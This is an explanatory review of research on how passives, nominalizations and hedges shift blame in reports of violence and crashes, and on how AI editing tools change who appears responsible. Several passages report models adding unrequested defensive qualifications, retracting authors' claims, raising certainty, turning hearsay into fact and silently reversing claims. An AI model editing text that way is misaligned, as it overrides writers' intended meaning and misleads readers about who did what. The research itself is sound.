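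In a 2001 study of writers, Bohner showed 67 German students one of two silent film scenes of a rape and asked them to describe it. They used the passive for 25% of the rapist's actions during the rape and for 9% of the other actions in the scene. One scene included details that fit rape myths, such as the woman dancing with the man beforehand. Among students who watched that scene, those who used more passives for the rape also tended to believe the myths more (a correlation of 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match) and to judge the incident less severe. There was no such link among students who watched the other scene.

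The students also wrote headlines. Those who used the verb "to rape" rated the woman's responsibility at about 1.3 on a seven-point scale, whether the verb was active or passive. Those who used the noun "rape" or avoided the word rated it at about 2.6. Nouns and euphemisms were therefore a better sign of victim-blaming than passives. The films may explain part of this difference, because the comparison combines students who watched different scenes, and they blamed the woman more after one scene than after the other. As in Buyruk and Boroditsky's study of accidental and deliberate damage, the students chose their own words, so their judgments may have produced the wording.

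In *Responsibility attribution in gender-based domestic violence*, Meluzzi, Pinelli and colleagues (2021) studied Italian newspapers and their readers. They collected 40 local articles about violence against women, keeping only cases in which the man's guilt was certain. Reporters still left him out of 69% of passives and 92% of nominalizations such as "the assault". Doubt about who did it can't explain these omissions, although a writer who has already identified the man doesn't need to do so again in every clause. Researchers have since used news reports of this kind to test automatic rewriting.

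In their main experiment, Meluzzi and colleagues gave 115 first-year students a 75-word story about a murder. The story had three versions, all of which mentioned the killer and his motive: "A man killed a woman out of jealousy", "A woman was killed by a man out of jealousy", or "The killing of a woman by a man out of jealousy". The students then chose who or what was responsible.

| Version | Chose the man | Chose jealousy |
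|---|---|---|
| Active | 94.7% | 2.6% |
| Passive with by-phrase | 68.4% | 21.1% |
| Nominalization with by-phrase | 56.4% | 41.0% |

These differences are large for sentences that contain the same facts. But some students may have chosen jealousy because they thought the question was about the man's motive, not because they excused him. Every version gave jealousy as the motive. When Meluzzi and colleagues asked how responsible the chosen culprit was, the answers did not differ reliably between versions.

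The effect was strongest among men. All ten men who read the active version chose the man, compared with three of the eleven who read the nominalization. Meluzzi and colleagues report a significant effect among women too (p = 0.009), but their test result corresponds to a p-value of at least about 0.1, which is not significant by the usual standard. The pattern resembles Henley and colleagues' finding, though 35 men are too few to settle whether men and women differ.

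### Road crashes

A crash report can leave out the driver by making the car the agent. This wording is so familiar that it is easy to miss, but *News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes* (Hannigan, 2021) points out that nobody reports an assault as "person hit by hammer".

Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019), in *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?*, tested whether small edits to such reports would change whom readers blamed. Nira (2020), in *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?*, lists three of them:

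| Before | After |
|---|---|
| "A pedestrian was hit and killed" | "A pedestrian was hit and killed by a car" |
| "A pedestrian was hit and killed by a car" | "A car hit and killed a pedestrian" |
| "A car jumped the curb" | "A driver drove over the curb" |

Readers of the driver-focused report blamed the pedestrian less and the driver more. BikePGH's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), a tip sheet for journalists, reports a 30% drop in blame for the pedestrian. Another version of the report added crash statistics and a description of the road. Hannigan writes that its readers shifted blame from the pedestrian to the road and were more likely to support lower speed limits and street design changes.

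Adding "by a car" supplies a cause, while changing "was hit and killed by a car" to "a car hit and killed" only changes the voice from passive to active. Replacing the car with a driver adds a person the original sentence did not mention. This is the reverse of Posavec's drone story, where the machine took over the operator's role. The driver-focused report also used "crash" instead of "accident". Because readers saw the changes together, nobody can tell which of them shifted the blame.

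An AI editor would need evidence that somebody was driving before it wrote "a driver". That used to be a safe assumption, but it is less safe now that some taxis are driverless.

A true detail can also imply blame, as with the weapon in the police story. In the opinion piece *Hey Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims* (2019), Goddard and her co-authors warn reporters about mentioning that a pedestrian was outside a crosswalk. They advise checking whether there was a crosswalk to use, and note that crossing elsewhere is often legal.

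### Missing information or grammar?

A sceptic could object that many of these results have little to do with grammar. "A man died in an officer-involved shooting" would be true even if a bystander had fired the fatal shot, so readers who hold the officer less responsible may be responding sensibly to a vaguer report.

Passives with a by-phrase allow a partial test because they change the grammar but keep the actor. In the US experiment, changing "A police officer killed" to "was killed by a police officer" lowered moral responsibility by only 2 points and did not change support for penalties. Support for penalties fell only when "officer-involved shooting" replaced the by-phrase. These results favour the sceptic, with some reservations. The 2-point drop has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and when the story mentioned no weapon, the by-phrase passive lowered moral responsibility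 by 6 points, a borderline result. Replacing the by-phrase also added a nominalization, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of leaving out the actor. Moreno-Medina and colleagues could not use "A man was killed" because readers would not have known that the police were involved.

The Italian murder story suggests the opposite, since the share of students who chose the man was 26 percentage points lower when a passive sentence named him than when an active one did. The results may differ because the researchers asked different questions. The American readers had to make a yes-or-no judgment about one officer, while the Italian students could choose between a man and his jealousy. Putting the man later in the sentence may have made students more likely to choose jealousy.

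Meluzzi and colleagues had also compared passives with and without a by-phrase, in an exploratory test on 159 people recruited largely through acquaintances. After a story about a beaten wife, 83% of those who read the by-phrase version answered "surely the man" when asked whom to accuse, compared with 53% of those who read the agentless version. After a murder story, the figures were 72% and 68%. Nearly everyone else chose "the man", so readers of the agentless passive still knew whom to accuse but may have been less sure. Meluzzi and colleagues concluded that the by-phrase made no clear difference. With about 35 readers per version and different results for the two stories, the test provides little evidence for or against an effect.

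The retellings in the US experiment give some idea of what readers had understood. Among readers of the active version, 92% wrote explicitly that an officer had shot or killed the man, compared with 90% for "was killed in an officer-involved shooting" and 76% for "died in an officer-involved shooting". Much of the effect of "died" could therefore come from some readers not realizing that an officer had killed the man.

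Uncertainty about who fired is a weaker explanation for "was killed in an officer-involved shooting", because readers seem to have understood who fired and still held the officer less responsible. Moreno-Medina and colleagues suggest that a more active description may give readers a more vivid picture or a stronger emotional response. But in the same coding, 19% of the people who read this version left out who did the killing when they retold it, compared with 7% for the active version. Some of them may have been less certain about the shooter than the 90% figure implies.

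For English readers, losing the agent probably matters more than the passive itself. If an AI rewrite changes "killed by a police officer" to "killed in an officer-involved shooting", it removes the information that the officer killed the person, and sensible readers will judge the officer on what is left. A tool that turns active sentences into passives with a by-phrase is likely to do less harm than one that cuts by-phrases from existing passives to save words.

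## Do hedges protect the person accused?

Hedges probably protect an accused person less than writers expect. In the most direct experiments, people disliked someone who had "allegedly" done something terrible as much as someone who had simply done it. Other studies found that rumours and hints do some damage, but less than plain accusations. AI systems can remove what protection there is by dropping a hedge, and some recent models also add doubts the writer never had.

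### What a hedge puts in doubt

The effect of a hedge depends on which part of the accusation it weakens. The table shows four ways to hedge the accusation that a nurse gave an overdose.

| Wording | What is uncertain | Effect on responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| "The nurse was on duty during the alleged overdose" | Whether there was an overdose | If there was none, nobody is responsible, and whoever reported it may look mistaken or dishonest |
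| "Someone gave an overdose, possibly the nurse" | Who gave it | Somebody is responsible, so doubt about the nurse casts suspicion on her colleagues |
| "The ward manager says the nurse gave an overdose" | Whether the manager is right | The nurse faces the full accusation, but the manager has to answer for it |
| "I may have given an overdose" | The writer's own part | The nurse admits less, and readers may see either honesty or evasion |

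An editor who replaces one of these hedges with another can shift the doubt from one person to another. Changing "someone gave an overdose, possibly the nurse" to "the alleged overdose" takes suspicion off the nurse's colleagues, but it also casts doubt on whether anyone harmed the patient.

Doubt about whether something happened can also fall on the person who reported it. End Violence Against Women's campaign guide *Reporting on rape* (2024) objects to "alleged" because the word "implies scepticism and mistrust towards the women reporting this crime". It argues that "deny" describes the man's answer without judging it.

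The closest experimental evidence comes from *Who's the "Real" Victim?*, which reports four experiments with 2,614 US adults. Participants read a report of an alleged sexual assault that presented the woman as the victim of an assault, presented the man as the victim of a false accusation, or took no position. Compared with readers of the neutral report, participants generally gave more support to the person presented as the victim and less to the other. An AI editor that shortens "the alleged victim" to "the victim" would therefore probably reduce support for the accused, although the experiments did not test the word "alleged" by itself.

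### How readers respond to "allegedly"

In *Clear judgments based on unclear evidence*, Baum, Rabovsky and colleagues (2018) tested whether hedges soften judgments of a person. In their first experiment, 32 people in Germany saw photographs of strangers and heard a sentence about each one. Some sentences were neutral. Others stated bad conduct as fact ("She drowned her baby in the bathtub") or reported it as gossip, with a phrase like "allegedly" or "people say".

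The hedges made no detectable difference. On a five-point scale, participants rated the strangers' likeability at 1.82 on average after a stated fact and 1.84 after gossip, compared with 3.38 after a neutral sentence. When they had to call each person negative or neutral, they chose "negative" 95% of the time after a fact and 93% after gossip. In a second experiment, with 24 people, they chose it 92% of the time after either one.

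People did notice the hedges. A separate group rated the gossip from the first experiment as less trustworthy than the facts, but only by about one point on an 11-point scale (5.70 against 6.65). "Allegedly" may fail to protect people partly because it creates so little doubt.

The set-up also made it hard for a hedge to work. Participants in the first experiment heard each sentence six times, so they may have remembered the accusation better than the hedge. Few people would feel neutral about someone who might have drowned a baby. Baum and colleagues also measured dislike, not blame, and a reader can think an accused person is probably innocent but still want to avoid her.

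*Rape Rumors* describes two studies in which readers responded to signs of doubt. They read headlines and short articles about an unfamiliar college, some of which presented a rise in sexual assaults as a fact, a rumour or a denied rumour. Both the rumour and the denial made readers more concerned than control articles did, but less concerned than articles that stated the rise as fact.

This conflicts with what Baum and colleagues found, perhaps because the readers were judging a college rather than a person. Calling something a rumour in a headline may also convey more doubt than using "allegedly" in the middle of a sentence. An experiment that measured belief, dislike and blame after the same hedged story would help settle the question.

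Attributing an accusation to someone else may not create much doubt either. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a paper on how language models handle reported claims, cites a study in which Ross and Pavlick tested 137 verbs that can introduce a claim and found that people tend to infer the claim is true. Many readers may therefore take "police say he did it" to mean much the same as "he did it".

### Hints and questions

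A writer can also hint at an accusation, as in the headline "Did the nurse give an overdose?" Kapferer, who reviews research on rumours and denials, reports that such innuendo is less persuasive than a direct accusation but still leaves a negative impression, even when its source has little credibility.

Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) propose in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* that people treat a leading question as evidence for what it implies because they assume the questioner has some reason for asking. The same reasoning could weaken a hedge, since readers may assume that a newspaper would not print a claim, even with "allegedly", without some grounds for it.

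In *Displacing Misinformation about Events*, Nyhan and Reifler (2015) tested innuendo about a fictional Alaska state senator, Don Swensen. Participants who read dispatches that linked his resignation to a scandal rated him lower than a control group did. According to Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation*, Rich and Zaragoza found that readers of a theft story had more trouble discarding a falsehood when the story only implied it than when the story stated it.

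None of these experiments tested a hedge about the writer's own conduct, such as "I may have given an overdose". This is a significant gap because people often ask AI to polish accounts of their own actions.

### When AI drops a hedge

No published study seems to have measured whether AI changes to hedges alter how much readers blame anyone. Researchers have measured the changes themselves, mostly in scientific and medical text. Dropping a "may have" turns a suspicion into an accusation. If a colleague watched the nurse give the overdose and the model adds "may have", the text presents a witnessed act as only a possibility.

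In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model judged which version expressed more certainty, without being told which was the original. Its judgments matched the consensus of human readers better than a typical reader's did, although the readers agreed only weakly with one another.

The paraphrases changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences. Across these and two other rewriting tasks, most of the models raised certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. One radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. Qwen3, a small open-weight model, dropped the hedge and presented the disease as the cause. An incident report that gives a nurse's mistake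 as a possible cause of an overdose contains a similar hedge.

Larger models made such changes too. When Claude Opus 4.7 paraphrased radiology sentences, it changed the certainty of 27% and raised it in 17%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of radiology sentences whose certainty had been raised rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. This could matter for an incident report that goes through several rounds of editing.

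These rates would probably be lower for ordinary documents. Belem and colleagues chose half of the radiology sentences because they contained a hedge or a similar marker, and when the models rewrote whole radiology reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of the sentences. Even when Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve both meaning and certainty, about 40% of the scientific rewrites still changed the certainty, though they now raised it about as often as they lowered it.

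Models also drop limits on how far a claim applies. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models often turned a result about a particular group into a general statement, though Claude models did this least often. The odds of such a statement were nearly five times as high in AI summaries of medical articles as in summaries by human experts. The tested models date from March 2025 or earlier. If a model did this to an accusation, "two nurses on the ward gave wrong doses" might become "nurses on the ward give wrong doses", which also blames nurses who made no mistake.

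A rewrite can also leave out who made a claim. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested models for newsroom use and found that they presented a source's concerns, quoted in a news article, as fact. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that is told "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" and stores a note that Alice now has administrator status. A later program could read the note and give her access she isn't entitled to.

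Kwon found this kind of loss in 55% of the faulty notes that AI memory systems made from conversational hearsay, but in only 7% of those made from business email. Accusations at work often start as hearsay. A system that stores "someone said the nurse gave an overdose" as "the nurse gave an overdose" also deletes the information an investigator would need to check the accusation.

### When AI adds one

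Some recent models add doubt when a user asks them to make a text more defensible. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT so that they would hold up under peer review. It counted the qualifications in the revisions that had no basis in the original paragraph.

In paragraphs that analysed results, the authors' originals contained 0.04 such qualifications per 100 words, while GPT-6 Astra's rewrites contained 1.30. GPT-6 Astra also retracted 8% of the authors' claims, which the other models almost never did. Other recent GPT models also retracted claims when they wrote a critical review of the paragraph and then revised the paragraph in response. After one such round, three GPT models retracted 11% to 25% of the claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one case,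 a statement that a network "has better stability properties" became a statement that the authors "do not claim" this.

How much the models hedged depended on the wording of the request. When Liao and colleagues asked the 12 models only to polish the paragraphs, none of them added unsupported qualifications. Asking GPT-6 Astra for scientific accuracy, without mentioning reviewers, produced about 80% of the effect. Peters and Chin-Yee had earlier found that asking older models for accuracy made their summaries more sweeping. The tasks differ, but users can't assume that asking for accuracy will leave a text's level of certainty unchanged.

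Some of the added caution was justified. Two PhD students who checked a sample of the changes against the full papers agreed that 13 of 18 retractions were warranted and one was unnecessary. They also agreed that, of 60 added qualifications, most of them by GPT-6 Astra, 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. But a model revising an incident report usually has no full record to check, so it may add the same doubts to a well-supported accusation as to a weak one.

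Readers may attribute the model's caution to the writer. Four other PhD students read GPT-6 Astra's rewrites without knowing where they came from. They rated the writers' certainty at 4.35 out of 5 when the model had only polished the text and 3.38 when it had tried to address a reviewer's concerns. Four readers are too few for a reliable figure. Still, a colleague who saw the overdose and asks a model to make her statement stand up to scrutiny could end up sounding unsure of what she saw.

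A model may also add doubt because the source contradicts what it learned in training. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models summarise pairs of documents that differed only in whether they made an accepted claim or a conflicting one. The models reported the accepted claims faithfully 4 to 32 percentage points more often. Their changes included replacing "confirmed" with "claims" or "alleges".

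Reversing a claim was sometimes a bigger problem than hedging it. One version of the open-weight model Tulu-3 hedged about 5% of its summaries of conflicting claims on safety-related topics and reversed the claim without warning in 47%. The gap was close to zero on subjective topics where the models had no firm belief. Models are therefore less likely to doubt an accusation because of their existing beliefs when it concerns an unknown nurse than when it contradicts a widely reported story.

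Unrequested disclaimers also turn up in business writing. In *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (Chang, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol expanded 25 short project drafts into formal reports for a supervisor, and a second model found 59 new defensive statements in them. One draft aimed to cut processing time from 14 days to five. The expanded report added that delivering the technology alone would not show that the project had met its objectives.

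Chang calls a statement over-defensive if it denies a claim nobody made, raises an unsupported doubt, repeats a limit that is already clear, weakens a supported claim with a word like "may", or answers an objection nobody raised. In an accusation, the most obvious danger is weakening a supported claim, but denying a claim nobody made can do similar harm. For example, adding "This does not establish that the nurse was at fault" to a note that only recorded the dose raises the question of fault.

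Telling the model to avoid defensive writing cut the number of defensive statements from 59 to 7, but the reports then contained 51 unsupported facts. Chang's solution uses three agents. One lists possible objections, another selects those an ordinary reader might raise, and a third writes the report after seeing only the selected ones. This left two defensive statements and no unsupported facts. Chang also tried a single instruction, which told the model that it need not consider doubts or claims missing from the draft. This left one defensive statement, and the report kept slightly more of the draft's claims than the three agents did.

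An instruction like this could stop a model from casting doubt on what a witness saw, but the model might still delete a "may have" that the witness had chosen carefully.

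## Which grammatical habits does AI editing bring into a text?

In an essay about self-driving cars, a university student mentioned "the death of an Arizona woman at the hands of a self-driving Uber". When GPT-5-mini revised the essay, it changed this to "the fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber". Abdulhai and colleagues print the two versions side by side to show how a model can alter an argument. They do not discuss who appears responsible for the death, so the reading below is an interpretation of their example, not one of their findings.

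| Student's draft | GPT-5-mini's revision | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "the death of an Arizona woman" | "the fatal Arizona collision" | The woman has disappeared. Readers can tell that somebody died, but not who. |
| "at the hands of a self-driving Uber" | "involving an autonomous Uber" | The car no longer kills anyone and only takes part in an event. |
| "accidents as a result of distracted drivers" | "crash rates caused by human error" | An abstract noun has replaced the drivers. |
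| "the technology is not equipped to make a decision" | "the technology is imperfect" | A particular failure has become a general weakness. |

The most important change is the word "involving", which places a participant at an event but leaves out what they did, as in "officer-involved shooting". A reader who didn't know the case could even think another car had hit the Uber.

The student's phrase is not ideal either, since "at the hands of" can suggest that the car meant to kill the woman. "A self-driving Uber struck and killed an Arizona woman" would have avoided this while still mentioning both the car and the woman. Neither version mentions anyone who built, tested or supervised the car.

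The student was already arguing for self-driving cars, so the milder wording suits the essay, and a human editor might have chosen it too. One example can't show how often models make such changes.

### Student essays

The Uber example comes from a comparison of human and AI revisions of the same 86 essays. University students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, arguing for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on each draft, and the student then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so they could compare each model's revision with the student's.

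The researchers used five kinds of instruction: a general revision, a "minimal" edit, a grammar correction, the completion of an essay from its first paragraph, and an expansion. Pronouns became about 40% to 60% less frequent in the general revisions. In the minimal edits, they still became 31% to 56% less frequent, while adjectives became 40% to 87% more frequent. When the students revised their own essays, the frequency of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5%.

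However, the label "minimal" is misleading, because the instruction "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count" limits the length but does not ask for small changes. The request to correct grammar is a better test of light editing. When GPT-5-mini and Gemini worked without the expert's comments, correcting grammar changed the essays' meaning at most about a fifth as much as making "minimal" edits did, by one automatic measure.

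An edit that removes a pronoun does not always remove an actor. The pronoun count includes words like "it", which often refer to things. Replacing a pronoun can also make the actor clearer, as when "They mislabelled the vial" becomes "The pharmacists mislabelled the vial". One has to read the sentences to find out what happened to the actors.

In one of several essays that Abdulhai and colleagues print in full, a student opposed to self-driving cars wrote that replacing every car "requires workers to scrap the old cars and build new ones". The student kept the mention of workers when revising. GPT-5-mini's minimal edit leaves them out and lists "manufacturing, disposal of old cars, and large-scale infrastructure changes". Its grammar edit also leaves them out.

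The same student also kept the phrase "accidents caused by human drivers". GPT-5-mini changed it to "accidents caused by human error" in its general, minimal and grammar edits, much as it had replaced the distracted drivers in the Uber essay. "Human error" still attributes the accidents to people, but it calls them all mistakes, including those caused by someone who chose to speed.

Other changes to this essay made actors clearer. The student had mentioned "the possibility for hackers to cause accidents". The minimal edit removed the hackers by changing this to "the potential for malicious interference", but the grammar edit kept them as the subject, writing that hackers "could cause collisions or disable safety features". The student's conclusion didn't say who should improve ordinary cars instead of building self-driving ones. The general edit named "policymakers and industry" as the ones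 who should slow the technology down.

A model can also make people look more responsible while writing in abstract nouns. Another essay begins with a car accident in which a roommate's friends "swerved on a windy and slippery road into a tree". The student then lists things that affect drivers in general, including tiredness and "perhaps even" alcohol, but doesn't say any of them applied to these friends. GPT-5-mini's general edit attributes the crash to bad road conditions, "impaired driving judgment" and a lapse of attention. "Impaired driving judgment" names no driver, but it turns the student's hint about the friends into an accusation.

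In the minimal edit of this essay, the model removed the agent in a more familiar way, by using the passive. It changed the student's "if we are not making smart decisions" to "when poor choices are made", although "we" returns a few words later.

Abdulhai and colleagues chose the printed essays to represent different types of student writing. The essays show that GPT-5-mini can remove an actor, add one or accuse one, but not how often it does each.

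### Personal stories

Stories about the writer's own life are a useful second test because they usually need "I", while an opinion piece can do without it. Van Nuenen used 300 stories, averaging 244 words, from sources including Reddit posts, written recollections and transcribed oral histories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three instructions, producing 2,700 rewrites. One instruction was to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and the third simply to rewrite it.

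The table shows how the first instruction changed five features of the narration.

| Feature | Examples | Change (d) |
|---|---|---|
| First-person action clauses | "I walked", "I saw" | −0.29 |
| All clauses with a verb of action or perception | | −0.31 |
| Causal connectives | "because", "as a result" | −0.47 |
| Retrospective framing | "looking back" | +0.49 |
| Abstract nouns | "situation", "realization" | +0.58 |

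As in the restaurant fire experiments, d is the size of a difference, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. A d of −0.29 does not mean that 29% of the clauses disappeared, and it can't be converted into a number of lost actors.

These effects are small to medium, and the models changed other aspects of style much more, such as average word length, where the effect was 1.50. First-person pronouns fell by only about 9%, compared with at least 31% for all pronouns in the student essays. The two figures are for different words in different kinds of text, but the smaller fall also makes sense because it is hard to retell someone's breakup without mentioning the person.

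An actor can also stay in the text but no longer be shown as the one acting. In one of van Nuenen's examples, the chief actuary of a health insurer says "we sell health insurance products". Gemini, asked only to rewrite this, referred to "our core business: providing health insurance". It also turned the actuary's "We have to make projections" into a role that "requires accurately forecasting healthcare costs". The word "our" still refers to the company, but as the owner of a business instead of the seller of a product. If a customer later complained about a price, the original would show more directly who had done the forecasting behind it.

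Removing causal connectives could affect who appears responsible even when every actor stays in the text. Suppose a nurse writes, "I gave the wrong dose because the pharmacy had mislabelled the vial." If a model changes this to "The pharmacy had mislabelled the vial. I gave the wrong dose", both actors are still agents, but the nurse no longer states that the mislabelling led to the wrong dose. Many readers would make the connection anyway. A rewrite can also express a cause with a verb such as "led to", which would not show up in a count of connectives.

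The result for connectives is also less stable than most of the others. When van Nuenen had the models rewrite 50 stories three times, most features came out almost the same each time (reliability above 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but connectives reached only 0.66. Individual rewrites can go against the average. When GPT-5.4 revised a breakup story, it added a "because". It kept "we broke up" but also described the act as "a mutual decision, made over the phone".

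### Asking the model to preserve the author's voice

In van Nuenen's test, asking the model to keep the writer's voice almost completely removed some of these changes but barely affected others.

| Change when asked to improve the story | When also asked to preserve the author's voice |
|---|---|
| Fewer clauses with action or perception verbs | Almost no change (d = −0.01) |
| More abstract nouns | Effect 76% smaller |
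| Fewer contractions, such as "can't" | Almost no change on average |
| Fewer first-person pronouns | Effect only about 10% to 15% smaller |
| Fewer causal connectives | Still fewer |
| More retrospective framing | Still more |

Van Nuenen suggests that users can control what a model adds better than what it removes. The models added abstract nouns less often but went on removing first-person pronouns, which fits this suggestion. However, they also mostly kept the action clauses and contractions that they had previously been removing, which the suggestion doesn't explain.

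Action clauses came back while first-person pronouns did not, possibly because "I", "me" and "my" also occur outside action clauses, in phrases such as "I think" or "my fault". Removing "I think" deletes a hedge, and removing "my fault" deletes an admission, but neither changes the number of action clauses. Van Nuenen reports the recovery for action clauses in general, not for those with "I", so it is unclear whether AI editing keeps sentences like "I gave the wrong dose".

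In one rewrite, Claude was asked to preserve the author's voice but still changed who got credit for an action. The author, who had comforted a stranger online, wrote, "I just made someone's day better!" Claude gave the credit to "a small, unplanned moment of kindness". It also changed "I became worried" to "Something inside me shifted". The first change replaces a person's action with a nominalization, which would also obscure who was responsible for a harmful act. Van Nuenen chose examples with large changes, so most rewrites were probably less extreme.

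The choice of model affected style more than the request did. When van Nuenen asked GPT-5.4 only to improve the stories, the average effect size across 13 features of style was 0.60. It was 0.93 for Claude and 0.97 for Gemini even when he asked them to preserve the author's voice. The features include first-person pronouns but mostly concern vocabulary and punctuation, so the models might rank differently on how they change the actors in a text.

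### Fewer passives, more nominalizations

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o used agentless passives at about half the human rate but used 2.1 times as many nominalizations. Looking for passives first, as people who worry about missing actors often do, could therefore be the wrong approach for AI prose.

The researchers started with 12,000 English texts, including news, fiction, academic writing and transcribed speech. They gave each model the first 500 or so words of each text and asked it to write 500 more in the same style. They compared the result with the human author's next 500 words, using software that counts 66 grammatical and stylistic features. They removed texts for which any model had refused or given an unusable answer, which left 8,290.

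The models included a base version and an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, each in two sizes. The base version had only learned to continue text, and the instruction-tuned version had been trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The instruction-tuned models in the study used nominalizations at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate, while the base models were closer to human writers. Larger models were no more human-like than smaller ones.

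The habit therefore seems to come from instruction tuning and not just from the texts a model learned from. Companies don't publish enough about this training to show which part is responsible. The training often relies on people who rate a model's answers. Some of them may have learned at school to avoid the passive, which might help explain why GPT-4o uses it so rarely, but this is a guess.

Counting passives alone could miss a responsibility shift because a model can replace a passive with a nominalization. Two of the examples from Abdulhai and colleagues show this:

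| Student's draft | AI revision |
|---|---|
| Self-driving cars are a topic that "is highly debated" | "The debate over self-driving cars intensified" |
| The technology is "being tested" | The cars are "undergoing extensive testing" |

Both revisions remove an agentless passive, but neither shows who is debating or testing. Someone counting passives would conclude that the text had become more direct. They would record the first revision as an improvement, even though it opens the sentence in which "at the hands of a self-driving Uber" became "involving an autonomous Uber", and that sentence no longer identifies the killer or the victim.

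The same thing could happen in an incident report. If a model changes "The nurse did not check the label. The wrong dose was given." to "A labelling oversight led to a medication error", it removes the only passive, but it also removes any mention of the nurse.

Counting nominalizations instead would create the opposite problem, because the software that Reinhart and colleagues used counts any noun formed from a verb or an adjective. That includes "robustness", which describes a quality and has no doer to omit. In a more relevant case, one Llama model wrote about schemes to reduce "deforestation, habitat destruction, and pollution" without saying who cuts down the forests. But that sentence is about the schemes, so a human author might also have left out the loggers.

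GPT-4o also used clauses beginning with an "-ing" verb 5.3 times as often as people did. A sentence with one of these clauses can show who acted or leave that person out. In "The nurse misread the label, giving the wrong dose", the nurse does both things. "The label came loose, leading to the wrong dose" gives the loose label as the cause and doesn't mention the nurse.

### Newer models and real edits

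GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, and the models in that study wrote new text instead of editing someone else's. A model continuing a story can choose its own events and actors, whereas an editor starts with those in the source text. The figures therefore describe a model's default writing style, which may or may not appear in its edits.

A newer comparison, *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the preference for nominalizations has lasted. The researchers had seven open-weight models, including Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Apertus, write conversations, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, stories and news reports. They usually gave the models only a description of the text to write, whereas Reinhart and colleagues gave models a passage to continue.

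Nieth and colleagues found that all seven models used more nominalizations than people did in all five kinds of writing, except for the two Qwen models when writing stories. Showing a model up to three human examples usually brought its overall style only slightly closer to human writing. The researchers do not list passives among the differences that held across models, so their results support the contrast only for nominalizations.

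Newer models may also use a narrower range of sentence structures. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Rios and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written news text with *New York Times* articles and found that newer, instruction-tuned models varied their grammar and vocabulary less than older models without instruction tuning. The two groups differ in both age and training, so the comparison can't show which reduced the variety. The study also did not examine whether the texts named the people who acted.

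Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, provide a larger set of before-and-after pairs from actual editing. They had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from papers on language technology that predate ChatGPT. For each passage, they randomly chose one of ten instructions that colleagues and students had reported using, such as "Please polish the following text".

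Names of organisations were more common in the human versions, even though the AI versions contained more proper nouns overall. This is the closest any of these studies comes to counting named actors. But an organisation in a technical paper is more likely to be a laboratory or data source than a party that might be at fault, and GPT-3.5 is now very old.

Miletić and Falk also found that GPT-3.5 often removed dates. This may be harmless in the introduction to a paper, but in an incident report, the date and time may be the only way to find out who was on duty. A rewrite without them could therefore protect someone the source text never named.

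Writers may not notice or reverse such losses, because a smoother text can be easy to accept. Miletić and Falk asked 20 researchers to compare 200 of the pairs. On average, the researchers found the AI versions clearer and more exciting, with no clear difference in trustworthiness. Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, some with an AI model. Those who had the model write much of the essay felt it was less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with it as people who wrote without AI were with theirs. Neither the researchers nor the essay writers were checking whether the text still showed who had done what.

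### Lost actors and moved actors

Together, the editing studies make it likely that AI revision removes actors more often than human revision does. GPT-5-mini, Gemini and Claude all cut pronouns far more than the students did, and the newer models in van Nuenen's study replaced some of the action in personal stories with abstract nouns. The studies of generated text also suggest that AI uses more nominalizations than people do. The evidence on passives is much weaker, since neither van Nuenen nor Abdulhai and colleagues report how many the models added or removed.

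But none of these studies tracks each actor from the source text to the rewrite. When the share of pronouns falls, an actor may have vanished, moved from "we sell" to "our business", or received a proper name. These outcomes affect who appears responsible differently, but the counts do not separate them or show whether the changes favour particular actors.

Added and removed actors can also cancel out in an average. In its general edit of the essay against self-driving cars, GPT-5-mini removed the workers who would scrap the old cars and added policymakers who should slow down the new ones. The number of actors may hardly have changed, but a reader would get a different idea of who has to act.

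## Does AI treat some actors more gently than others?

AI models often write differently about opposing political sides, and their edits can push a post towards one side of an argument. It is unclear whether they also remove some actors from a text more readily than others, because the closest studies measured bias, stance or trust rather than who appears to have acted.

### Losing one side's actors or both

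Suppose a reporter describes violence at a march, and a model shortens the report in one of two ways.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Source text | "Police injured 12 protesters. Protesters injured three officers." |
| Uniform loss | "Twelve protesters and three officers suffered injuries." |
| Selective loss | "Twelve protesters suffered injuries. Protesters injured three officers." |

A rewrite can remove actors uniformly, whoever they are, or selectively, removing some more than others. Selective loss moves blame between sides. In the last version, only the protesters injure anyone, so a careless reader might blame them for all 15 injuries. Uniform loss can also favour one side. The police caused 12 of the injuries, so they benefit more when the text no longer mentions who injured whom.

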